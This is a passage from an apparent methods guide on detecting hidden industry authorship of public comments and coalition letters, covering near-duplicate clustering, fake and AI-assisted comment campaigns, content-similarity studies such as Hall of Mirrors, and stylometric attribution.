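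A legislature's drafting files sometimes show where a bill came from when its text can't. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office emailed the legislature's drafting staff a campus free-speech bill to be "drafted as stated". The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, had written the bill. More than half of the states keep such files confidential, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

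A private coalition has no drafting file that the public can request, but its organiser may have sent the draft to every organisation it hoped to recruit. Organisations that declined to sign are worth asking as well as signatories, because they may still have the email and its attachment and have less reason to protect the organiser.

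## Tracing many public comments to one template

A comment campaign can put thousands of copies of its template into a docket, whereas a coalition letter leaves only one document to examine. Software can therefore find the campaign's shared text even if nobody has leaked the template. Investigators need other evidence to establish who wrote the template, who paid, and whether the people named on the comments agreed to send them.

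Suppose 500 submissions contain the same 200-word letter against a licensing rule for AI models. The letters could have come from:

- an open form-letter campaign, in which a group publishes the letter under its own name and asks supporters to send it;
- a campaign with a hidden organiser, in which real people agree to send the letter but the company or association behind it doesn't identify itself;
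- false attribution, in which someone files the letter in the names of people who never agreed to it or don't exist.

The 500 texts would look the same in all three cases. A campaign can also both hide who organised it and attribute comments falsely, or collect some signatures honestly and invent the rest.

Searching the web for a distinctive sentence is a quick first check, because an open campaign usually posts its letter on a public page. Finding no page is only weak evidence that no template exists, since organisers delete pages and also send templates by email.

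### How much of the record is in clusters

Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, a technique for estimating shared word sequences, to sort 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov into 7.94 million clusters of near-duplicates. They counted a comment with no near-duplicate as a cluster of one.

| Comments in the cluster | Number of clusters | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,830,939 | 72.6% |
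| 2–5 | 94,235 | 2.1% |
| 6–100 | 9,976 | 1.5% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,093 | 3.5% |
| Over 1,000 | 424 | 20.3% |

Of the clusters, 98.7% contain a single comment, while 424 very large ones contain a fifth of all comments. The largest has 98,422 comments sent to the Department of the Interior for its 2017 review of national monuments.

Small clusters may matter more for detecting hidden industry authorship. A trade association that sends a template to a few member companies would produce a cluster of perhaps two to five comments. There are too many clusters of that size to read, and many are presumably one person submitting twice, so an investigator might start with those that contain comments from different organisations.

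A smaller study, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), examined 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of the 6,513 comments it found that addressed a specific requirement in a proposed rule, 34.3% were in clusters of near-identical comments. The largest cluster had 608 comments. The sample favoured rules that attracted a lot of attention, so the 34.3% figure is probably too high for EPA rules in general.

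Counting each cluster once made some requirements appear less contested. The number with at least five commenters fell from 168 to 149. The other 19 had reached five only because of form letters.

Fan and Yao counted two comments as near-identical if their Jaccard similarity on three-word sequences was at least 0.7. That rule tolerates a changed greeting but not a long personal addition. A 200-word template has 198 such sequences. If a supporter adds $k$ words at the start, the similarity to the original is

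$$J = \frac{198}{198+k}$$

The similarity score between a comment and its template falls below 0.7 once a supporter adds 85 words, even though the comment still contains the entire template. An investigator who has found the template can catch these comments by measuring what share of the template's word sequences each one contains. That share stays at 100% however much the supporter adds.

A cluster supports the claim that its comments have a common source, which is the second rung of the ladder of claims. Whoever sent the earliest comment didn't necessarily draft the template, and may be an ordinary supporter who responded quickly. The filing data may not help much to identify the drafter either. In the bulk EPA data that Fan and Yao downloaded, the field for the submitter's organisation was always empty. They had to guess from comment titles whether each comment came from an organisation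 or an individual, and the share from organisations was 28.6% under one reasonable rule and 14.4% under another.

ACUS recommends that agencies use software to remove duplicates from mass comments. This is sensible for reading the arguments, but agencies should keep the names and filing data from every copy so that they can check whether each named person consented.

### The net neutrality comments

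In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging more for faster delivery (Arbel, 2021). The FCC received about 22 million comments on the repeal. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Contractors working for the broadband industry had submitted more than 8.5 million of these, according to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1736* (2026).

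Fake comments also came from outside the industry. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes 7.7 million of them to a 19-year-old college student. The Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* reports that there were fakes on both sides and that the industry also paid for half a million letters to Congress.

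The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast. According to the attorney general, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the industry hired lead generators, firms that recruit people online for marketing campaigns. These firms offered gift cards and sweepstakes entries to attract supporters, but nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses".

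Paying a contractor to enrol real supporters is different from forging comments, and the quoted passage attributes the forgery to the lead generators. The attorney general's report doesn't name the companies that funded the campaign, so membership of Broadband for America isn't enough to show that a particular company paid for it, let alone that it knew about the forgery.

Clustering could have grouped the comments that shared wording, but uncovering the budget, the contracts, or whether a given person had ever filled in a form requires records or testimony. An attorney general can subpoena these, but outside researchers generally can't.

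### Gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles region, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while its agenda items typically draw fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology also ran the report, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

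Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. The gas company may therefore have funded the campaign, but California Strategies has more than 100 clients, Klink also runs his own firm, and he did not answer questions about who paid.

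Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several comments came from the same CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. One comment, according to the article, thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a platform might send messages that way for people who had agreed. The misplaced thanks suggest that someone sent a template to the wrong kind of recipient, which could also happen in an honest campaign.

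Klink said CiviClick had informed residents about the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached over half a million people from its database. If so, it obtained roughly one message for every 25 people it approached. CiviClick's records of who responded, when, and to what request could provide strong evidence for or against this account.

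The Los Angeles Times described the comments as AI-generated. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Clustering the comments by similar wording would partly test his denial. A few large clusters would be consistent with it, while thousands of differently worded messages could have come from AI or from residents writing their own.

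Agency insiders told the newspaper that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible, but the board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about costs.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun.

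### Emails to the Bay Area board

The officials' request also covered a campaign further north, where board members of the Bay Area Air District received emails in 2025 from the Common Sense Coalition opposing air-quality rules. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, had organised the coalition, which used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features.

The San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 people who said they had not consented to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." These accounts are good evidence of false attribution in those cases, but they do not show whether the Council, Speak4 or someone else put the names on the emails, or whether the people in charge knew.

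*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron belongs to the Council and could lose business from a rule phasing out gas water heaters. But by then the emails were months old, and the Chronicle had already reported on them. The Council did not answer questions about what the payment was for. The disclosure shows that a company with an interest in the outcome supported the organiser, but not that it paid for the emails.

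Green reports that a software company working for the Council sent at least 85 letters. An investigator could find a campaign of that size by looking for small clusters, but would miss it if the search were limited to clusters of over 100. Emails sent directly to board members may never reach the public docket, in which case the investigator would have to request them.

### When every copy is different

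A language model can write a separate version of the template for each name. A heavily paraphrased sentence may share no three-word sequence with the original, so 20,000 well-varied comments could appear as 20,000 single-comment clusters. An agency that counted clusters to adjust for mass campaigns would treat one template as 20,000 independent comments.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that some campaigns already use software to reorder sentences and swap synonyms, so their data overstate the number of distinct comments and understate the size of campaigns. The 72.6% of comments without a near-duplicate is therefore an upper limit on the share that people wrote independently, and the true share may be well below it. Fan and Yao's comments date from 2010 to 2022, so hardly any can have come from a chatbot. A similar campaign today might produce far fewer near-identical copies.

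Even when a template has been reworded, investigators can look for a shared sending address, bursts of submissions, repeated statistics and the same factual mistake in different words. The kinds of claims in the comments may also be a clue. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to comment on proposed rules, 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8% of people's. Hundreds of supposed residents who all argue about procedure would deserve a closer look. But a campaign can tell the model to invent personal stories, so these are only weak evidence that a comment is genuine.

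Proving that AI wrote a comment would not show whether the person named on it consented, and a comment typed by a human can still be forged. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. That person has agreed to object, whatever one thinks of the method.

### Asking the people named

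The most direct test of consent is to contact the people whose names are on the comments. It works equally well on identical and rewritten texts, so it matters more as clustering becomes less reliable. In another campaign that involved CiviClick, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails, apparently from constituents, that supported a gas pipeline. The constituents said they had not sent them.

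The South Coast district tried the same thing on a larger scale, contacting 172 people, but only five replied. Two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency said this was too little to judge the whole batch, which seems right. Among the 172, the share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had authorised theirs, to 99%, if none had.

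Five replies are also too few to give an error rate for the other 20,000 comments. Even if only 30% of the people named would deny their comments, five replies would include three or more denials about one time in six. The three denials are still a good reason to investigate those comments.

People who reply may also differ from those who don't. Someone angry about a forged comment has a stronger motive to answer, which would make the campaign look worse than it was, but an invented person can't answer, which would make it look better. Sending more of the same messages won't solve this, because at the South Coast response rate, 100 replies would require about 3,400 contacts, and 97% of the people would still be silent. A smaller random sample with repeated attempts by phone and post would be more informative, especially if the investigator finds contact details independently rather than using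 those in the comment.

The questions should separate consent from authorship:

1. Did you agree to send a comment to this agency?
2. Did you see the text before it went?
3. Who asked you, and whom did they say they were working for?

If a named commenter says they never agreed to send a comment, that points to false attribution. Someone who agreed to send one but never saw the text gave a weaker kind of consent. Someone who approved the text but was never told who was behind the request may have taken part in a campaign with a hidden organiser. People forget clicking a button, so each denial needs checking against the platform's record of when and how that person agreed.

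Groups that supported the South Coast rules instead built a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look themselves up. It should turn up individual cases with little effort. It also lists a second firm, Swing Strategies, as a bulk submitter. Its results can't show how common false attribution was, because people choose whether to search. The site also introduces the question in a leading way, by telling visitors that someone may have fabricated comments for fossil fuel interests.

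### Looking for campaigns in AI dockets

The best-documented cases above concern broadband and gas heaters. Spangher and colleagues' data offer only a hint about AI policy, because they count large clusters by agency, not subject. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that consulted on open AI models, had no clusters of over 100 comments in 19 dockets. NIST, the standards agency, had 17 such clusters, but these may have nothing to do with AI. Neither figure rules out a template that a few dozen companies used.

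The short AI comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* set aside would be a good place to look for templates, since most form letters are short enough to be among them. Clustering those comments and contacting a random sample of the people named in each cluster would be a fairly cheap first study.

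## Comparing content when the wording differs

Even if a drafter rewords a letter enough to defeat a search for copied passages, it will normally still make the company's demands, and often give the same reasons, since there would be little point in sending it otherwise. Software can also compare the demands and reasons in different documents. It is fairly good at finding organisations that agree with each other, but it can't easily show why they agree.

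### Methods for comparing subject and argument

The simplest method uses weighted word vectors. It starts from the word counts behind cosine similarity and gives rare words more influence. The usual scheme, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by

$$\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word.

Suppose 100 organisations respond to a proposal to license AI models. Three of them are a company that hosts open-weight models (models that anyone can download), a university lab that teaches with such models, and a consumer group worried about fraud. This invented table shows the weights of five words and how often each organisation uses them:

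| Word | Submissions containing it | Weight | Hosting company | University lab | Consumer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| licence | 100 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cost | 50 | 0.69 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| open-weight | 10 | 2.30 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| students | 10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fraud | 10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Using raw word counts, the company's similarity is 0.96 to the lab and 0.63 to the consumer group, mainly because everyone writes "licence". With the weights, these figures fall to 0.90 and 0.02.

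The weighted scores correctly pick out the company and the lab as making the same kind of case, but the two may never have been in contact. A licensing rule could take away the company's customers and the lab's teaching materials, so both write about the cost of licensing open-weight models. Shared interest is the main alternative to hidden authorship as an explanation for any match in content. More accurate software doesn't remove this problem, because it also gets better at detecting matches that come from shared interests.

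Word counts treat "licence" and "permit" as unrelated. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) partly fixes this. It arranges the weighted counts in a table $X$, with a row for each word and a column for each document, and finds the closest approximation that uses only $k$ underlying dimensions, often a few hundred:

$$X \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

Here $U_k$ gives each word's position on those dimensions, $V_k$ gives each document's position, and $\Sigma_k$ gives the importance of each dimension. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so a letter about permits can resemble one about licences.

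Sentence embeddings also take word order into account, but the models that produce them accept only a limited length of text at once, so long submissions have to be split or summarised first.

None of these methods reliably separates agreement from opposition. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*. One speech called for the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the US, to start as soon as possible, while a lobby group's paper urged the European Commission not to adopt it. The embeddings of their summaries had a cosine similarity of 0.904, only slightly lower than the 0.916 for a speech and a paper that both supported a new European pension product.

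An entailment model can catch such errors. Given two statements, it estimates the probability that one implies the other, that they contradict each other, or that neither relation holds. Suresh and colleagues discarded any match for which contradiction was more probable than implication, which removed the Privacy Shield pair. The same check makes sense for a policy docket, where opponents share most of their vocabulary. But it can't distinguish two allies who wrote independently from a drafter and a signatory.

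### The data behind *Hall of Mirrors*

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether US nonprofits echo the companies that fund them. They began with 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016. Of these, 892 commented on at least one federal rule from 2003 to 2016, and 532 had a charitable foundation.

Foundations' tax filings must list every grant of more than $5,000. Bertrand and colleagues used these lists to identify 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented on at least one rule.

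In a typical year, the companies gave about $250 million to nonprofits that at some point commented on the same rules as they did. That was about 47% of the estimated amount they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of the money presumably had nothing to do with rulemaking. But the data omit direct gifts from companies or their executives, which would have been a better way to hide a payment.

### Grantees comment on the same rules

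Across all possible combinations of a company, a nonprofit and a year, the company and nonprofit commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of cases. The rate was about 1.17 percentage points higher when the company's foundation had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before.

Shared interests could easily produce such a gap. A drug company's foundation is likely to support health charities, and both will comment on health rules. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself over time:

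$$C_{fgt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{fgt} + \delta_{fg} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{fgt}$$

$C_{fgt}$ records whether firm $f$ and nonprofit $g$ commented on the same rule in year $t$, and $D_{fgt}$ records whether there had been a recent gift. The fixed effect $\delta_{fg}$ is a separate constant for each pair that absorbs whatever about the pair stays the same over time, such as a common interest in health. The year fixed effect $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever is common to all pairs in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{fgt}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta_1$ measures how much more often a pair comments together after a gift than at other times.

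With these controls, the gap fell from 1.17 percentage points to 0.133, so lasting features of the pairs seem to account for almost nine-tenths of it. The remaining gap is a 76% increase over the average rate of 0.175%. In a stricter version that also allowed for years in which a particular company or nonprofit was unusually active, the increase was 46%.

The 76% overstates the increase for pairs with a recent gift, because it is relative to the average for all pairs, most of which had no recent gift. Pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule in roughly 1.3% of cases. Without the 0.133 points, their rate would have been about 1.2%, so the increase for these pairs is only around a tenth. An investigator who finds that a nonprofit took a company's money and then commented on the same rule as the company should expect an explanation other than the gift most of the time.

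The timing does suggest that the gifts matter, though. Gifts in the year before a comment strongly predicted joint commenting, but in the strictest model, gifts in the year after did not. If general friendliness between the company and the nonprofit explained the link, gifts in both years should have predicted joint commenting.

### Their comments are closer to the donor's

Bertrand and colleagues next used LSA to measure how similar a company's comment was to a nonprofit's comment on the same rule. They also ran the comparison after subtracting each organisation's average vector from its comments, so that its habitual vocabulary would not count. The table shows how much more similar the comments were after a recent gift, as a percentage of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary):

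| What the comparison holds constant | Increase | Increase with habitual vocabulary removed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, the company and the nonprofit | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The rule and the particular pair | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| The rule, and the combination of agency, industry and type of nonprofit | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The estimates in the top row are statistically solid. The others, which account better for shared interests, are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

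All the effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 6.1% means a pair with a recent gift would score higher than a comparable pair without one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

However, a small average can hide a few large effects. If one gift in 50 led to a comment three standard deviations closer to the donor's and the other 49 changed nothing, the average increase would be 6% of a standard deviation, the same as if every grantee leaned very slightly towards its donor. Occasional ghost-writing would produce the first pattern, but we can't tell from the published averages which one occurred.

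Bertrand and colleagues also checked whether grantees were opposing their donors in similar language. They scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words designed for financial documents. A recent gift made no reliable difference to how closely the grantee's and donor's scores agreed. This is evidence against systematic opposition, but not evidence that grantees adopted their donors' views, which would probably have brought the scores closer together. An entailment model would test agreement more directly.

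An example from Bertrand and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The next year both told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out borrowers who couldn't afford a large down payment. Bertrand and colleagues do not allege deception, and Greenlining had its own obvious reason to object. Its comment might have looked much the same whether or not the bank had suggested the argument.

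### The agency gives the donor more attention

Bertrand and colleagues then compared each company's comment with the discussion of comments that the agency published with the final rule. Among companies that had commented on the same rule, the discussion was 16% of a standard deviation more similar to a company's comment if one of its recent grantees had commented too. Removing habitual vocabulary reduced the difference to 11%.

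Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited these companies by name 33% more often. Across all agencies, the citation effects were much smaller, and some were not statistically significant.

Both results measure how much attention the agency gave to arguments more than whether those arguments succeeded, because an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. The comparison also left out the text of the regulation. Fisman, a co-author, wrote a short summary, also titled *Hall of Mirrors*, that describes the content of the regulations as more similar to the company's comments. The published article supports only the claim about the agency's discussion.

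Another possible explanation is that a company that cares a lot about one rule may both give money to its allies and write an unusually thorough comment, which could attract the agency's attention by itself. Controlling for lobbying spending barely changed the results, which makes this less likely. But the lobbying records show which agency a company lobbied, not how much it cared about a particular rule.

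### Explanations that remain

Bertrand and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial and discuss two main explanations. One is "comments for sale", where nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. The other is "facilitation", where a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and helps them afford to comment.

The fixed effects remove only interests that stay the same, so they can't separate a donor's influence from a change in the nonprofit's own preferences. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 working-paper version of *Hall of Mirrors* that a gift may coincide with such a change. For example, a proposal to restrict open-weight AI models could alarm a company and a nonprofit at the same time. The company might then fund the nonprofit, and both would comment, without either changing the other's mind.

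Comparing within a single agency, industry and type of nonprofit makes such coincidences less likely, but an agency can deal with many unrelated subjects. A trade association could also have briefed both organisations.

Facilitation can mislead an agency even if the nonprofit believes everything it submits. The company chooses which nonprofits to fund, so those that disagree with it don't get the money and may not comment. The agency then sees wider support for the company's position than it otherwise would.

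In some cases, it is hard to dismiss the possibility that a group sold its support. Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In 2014 the conference filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying materials. Its director later said it was clear that getting the money meant supporting the utilities' position.

In another case, recipients of corporate gifts submitted written testimony supporting a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio utility. File metadata showed that a lobbyist for the company created all the documents. This is closer to proof of hidden authorship than any of the statistical results, but it came from the files rather than from comparing content. Such cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and journalism, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

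### Lobby papers and speeches in the European Parliament

Suresh and colleagues had no payment data. They looked for members of the European Parliament (MEPs) whose speeches between 2014 and 2019 agreed with the position papers of lobby groups. They count trade unions and campaign groups as lobby groups.

They collected 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups and 51,432 speeches, and had a language model summarise each in a few sentences. They embedded the summaries and scored each pairing of an MEP and a group by their most similar pair of texts, after the entailment check.

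Suresh and colleagues had no list of true links to test these scores against, so they used two substitutes: whether the MEP or the group had ever retweeted the other, and whether they had declared a meeting. The meeting records covered only the next parliamentary term and 125 re-elected MEPs.

The headline result is an AUC of 0.77. This means that if someone picks one linked pair and one unlinked pair at random, the linked pair has the higher score 77% of the time. It does not mean that 77% of the links the software reports are real. Simpler methods give some perspective:

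| Method | AUC for retweets | AUC for meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same country | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Number of position papers times number of amendments | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Similar content, with the entailment check | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Comparing the texts clearly helps with the retweets, but for the meetings it does only a little better than counting how many documents each side produced. Prolific groups and busy MEPs may meet more often. They also have more chances of producing one very similar pair of texts, so a high score based on the best match partly reflects how much they wrote.

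False positives are a bigger problem than one would guess from the AUC. At the chosen threshold, the software found 32.5% of the retweet links and wrongly flagged 5% of the pairs without one. The 666 MEPs and 1,676 groups with known Twitter accounts form about 1.1 million pairs, of which only 8,754 had a retweet. If the rates apply to all of these pairs, the software would flag about 2,800 pairs with a retweet and 55,000 without, so only one flagged pair in 20 would have a retweet.

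Many of the other 19 may well agree even though they have never retweeted each other, so a missing retweet is poor evidence of disagreement. Meetings don't reliably show agreement either, since MEPs also meet groups they oppose.

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2024) gave the published version a more cautious title, *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP*, replacing "influence" with "alignments". They warn that treating matches as influence without further investigation could harm MEPs' reputations, and they don't name individual pairs. An investigator who has only a content match should probably be as careful.

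### Industry papers and the EU's AI rules

Campaign groups have made similar comparisons by hand for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares proposed changes to the AI Act and data protection law with demands from technology companies and their associations.

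Some of the Commission's proposals closely match industry requests. The AI Act required companies to register certain AI systems even if they had judged them not to be high-risk. Dot Europe, an industry association, asked for an exemption for these systems, and the Commission proposed deleting the requirement. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council wanted wider permission to use sensitive personal data to correct bias in AI systems, and the Commission proposed widening it.

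Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a person's request for their own data if answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission's proposal allowed refusal when the person was abusing the right of access for purposes unrelated to data protection. Both would weaken the same paragraph of the law, but on different grounds. The German government had also lobbied for the Commission's change, so a match with industry's demands doesn't show how the idea reached the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think that lobbying by insurers was probably decisive for the change on automated decisions.

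Their comparison makes a reasonable case that the Commission gave the industry much of what it wanted. But it has no control group, and it doesn't report how many industry demands the Commission ignored or how often the proposals matched other organisations' demands. A stronger test would be to list every respondent's demands before looking at the proposal, then compare how many of each group's demands the Commission adopted.

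Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used a broader design, applying computer-assisted content analysis to study how interest groups influenced the original AI Act through its public consultation. Including many groups lets researchers compare those that got their way with those that didn't, but it still measures influence rather than drafting.

Similar policy positions are easily mistaken for evidence of industry drafting. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of eight major changes align closely with the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups, and adds that it looks very much as if the industry "did the drafting". The alignment doesn't support that conclusion, because Commission officials could have read the consultation responses, agreed with them and written the proposals themselves.

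A match with the proposal also doesn't mean that the industry will get the final law it wants. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted to postpone parts of the AI Act, as the industry had asked (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). But it kept the registration requirement in a simpler form, according to *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Matheson.

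### Applying content comparison to one letter

These studies support claims about influence or alignment across many documents, but they are much less helpful for judging a single coalition letter. *Hall of Mirrors* reports a 6.1% effect. Assuming a bell curve, if a nonprofit's comment is two standard deviations more similar to a company's than average, the odds that the company recently gave to the nonprofit are only about 13% higher. Even proof of a gift would not show who wrote the comment.

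A content score is still a quick way to decide which candidates' documents to read first, once the investigator has checked it against the control letters and had an entailment model or a person remove matches whose texts disagree with each other.

Investigators can also compare an organisation's statements from before and after it received industry funding. Its earlier statements are a better control than other organisations' letters because they reflect its own interests. For example, the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time it accepted $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it began calling the scientific evidence "unclear".

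If a signatory to an AI letter reversed its position soon after receiving a grant from a company, an investigator would have good reason to ask why. New evidence, new leadership or the company's arguments could each explain the change, and the signatory might still have written every word itself.

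## Comparing writing style

Stylometry compares small writing habits, such as how often a text uses the word "which". Two organisations that want the same law will make similar demands, but they have no shared reason to have the same habits. Stylometry can therefore, in principle, distinguish a drafter from an ally who merely agrees, which a comparison of content can't do, although coalition letters are poor material for it in practice.

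### Small words and the Federalist Papers

Function words such as "of", "which" and "upon" hold sentences together and have little meaning of their own. Writers use them constantly, whatever the subject, and seldom think about them. How often writers use a word like "licence", by contrast, depends mostly on the topic.

The classic demonstration of comparing writing style used the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Historians disputed whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. The two men's styles were very similar, with average sentence lengths of 34.55 and 34.59 words, according to Time. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace combined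 the evidence from 30 such words and concluded that Madison had written all 12.

A single word can be strong evidence of who wrote a long text. At their usual rates, Hamilton would use "upon" an average of six times in a 2,000-word essay, and Madison would use it about once in every three such essays. If the uses are scattered at random, Madison is about 290 times as likely as Hamilton to write an essay of that length without "upon". For a 500-word essay, the ratio is only about four. Both ratios are probably too high, because a writer's habits vary from one document to the next.

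Mosteller and Wallace had a fairly easy case because one of only two candidates almost certainly wrote each essay, but critics still dispute the details. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* questions the imbalance between 51 essays by Hamilton and 14 by Madison, the choice of other comparison texts, and the effect of nearly a thousand small editorial changes.

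### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Delta, in 2002. It uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts, often 100 or 150 of them, and standardises the frequency of each:

$$z_i(X)=\frac{f_i(X)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $f_i(X)$ is the frequency of word $i$ in text $X$, while $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across the collection. As *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains, this gives every word equal weight. Without it, differences in "of" would swamp differences in "upon". Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the disputed text $D$ and a candidate's writing $C$:

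$$\Delta(D,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(D)-z_i(C)\right|$$

A lower value means a closer match. Here is an example with invented frequencies per 1,000 words:

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed letter | Law firm | Trade association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 30 | 4 | 36 | 34 | 28 |
| to | 32 | 4 | 28 | 30 | 36 |
| which | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| upon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

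For "of", the letter's z-score is (36 − 30)/4, or 1.5. The law firm's is 1.0 and the trade association's is −0.5, so they differ from the letter by 0.5 and 2.0. Averaging over all four words gives

$$\Delta(\text{letter},\text{law firm})=\frac{0.5+0.5+0.5+1.0}{4}=0.625$$

$$\Delta(\text{letter},\text{trade association})=\frac{2.0+2.0+2.5+2.0}{4}=2.125$$

The law firm is clearly closer. Anyone can see which words produced the result, which helps in spotting mistakes. For example, if most of a match came from "shall", both texts might just quote a lot of legislation. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) proposes two new versions of Delta and ways to show which words drive a result.

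Many researchers also count character sequences. The phrase "the quick" contains the three-character sequences "the", "he " and "e q". These sequences capture punctuation, spelling and word endings as well as whole words.

Comparing common words and comparing character sequences can give different results. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, tested the theory that her husband Percy wrote the novel. When they mapped the texts by common words, *Frankenstein* was closest to Mary Shelley's other novels. When they mapped them by character sequences, it was again far from Percy's work, but it was unclear whether the nearest novels were hers or her father's. An investigator who uses both methods should report the results of each.

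### When the drafter isn't on the list

Attribution picks the candidate whose writing is closest to the disputed text, so it always returns a name, even when none of the candidates wrote the text. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* describes the task as finding the most likely author given a set of documents by known authors. In the example, Delta would pick the law firm even if neither the firm nor the trade association wrote the letter.

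Verification tests whether a particular candidate wrote the text, so it can rule out every candidate. Investigators of hidden authorship usually need this option because the true drafter may be someone they haven't considered.

Suppose the control set in the example includes a letter by an uninvolved lawyer, who uses the four words 36, 30, 5 and 1 times per 1,000. Her Delta from the disputed letter is 0.25, much lower than the law firm's 0.625, so the law firm came first only because the list was short.

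The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter developed, turns this comparison into a test:

1. Collect similar documents by people who did not write the disputed text. These are the impostors.
2. Choose a random half of the words or character sequences.
3. Using only that half, check whether the candidate's writing is closer to the disputed text than every impostor's is.
4. Repeat this, say, 100 times with a different random half each time.
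5. Accept the candidate only if they come first in more than a preset share of the rounds.

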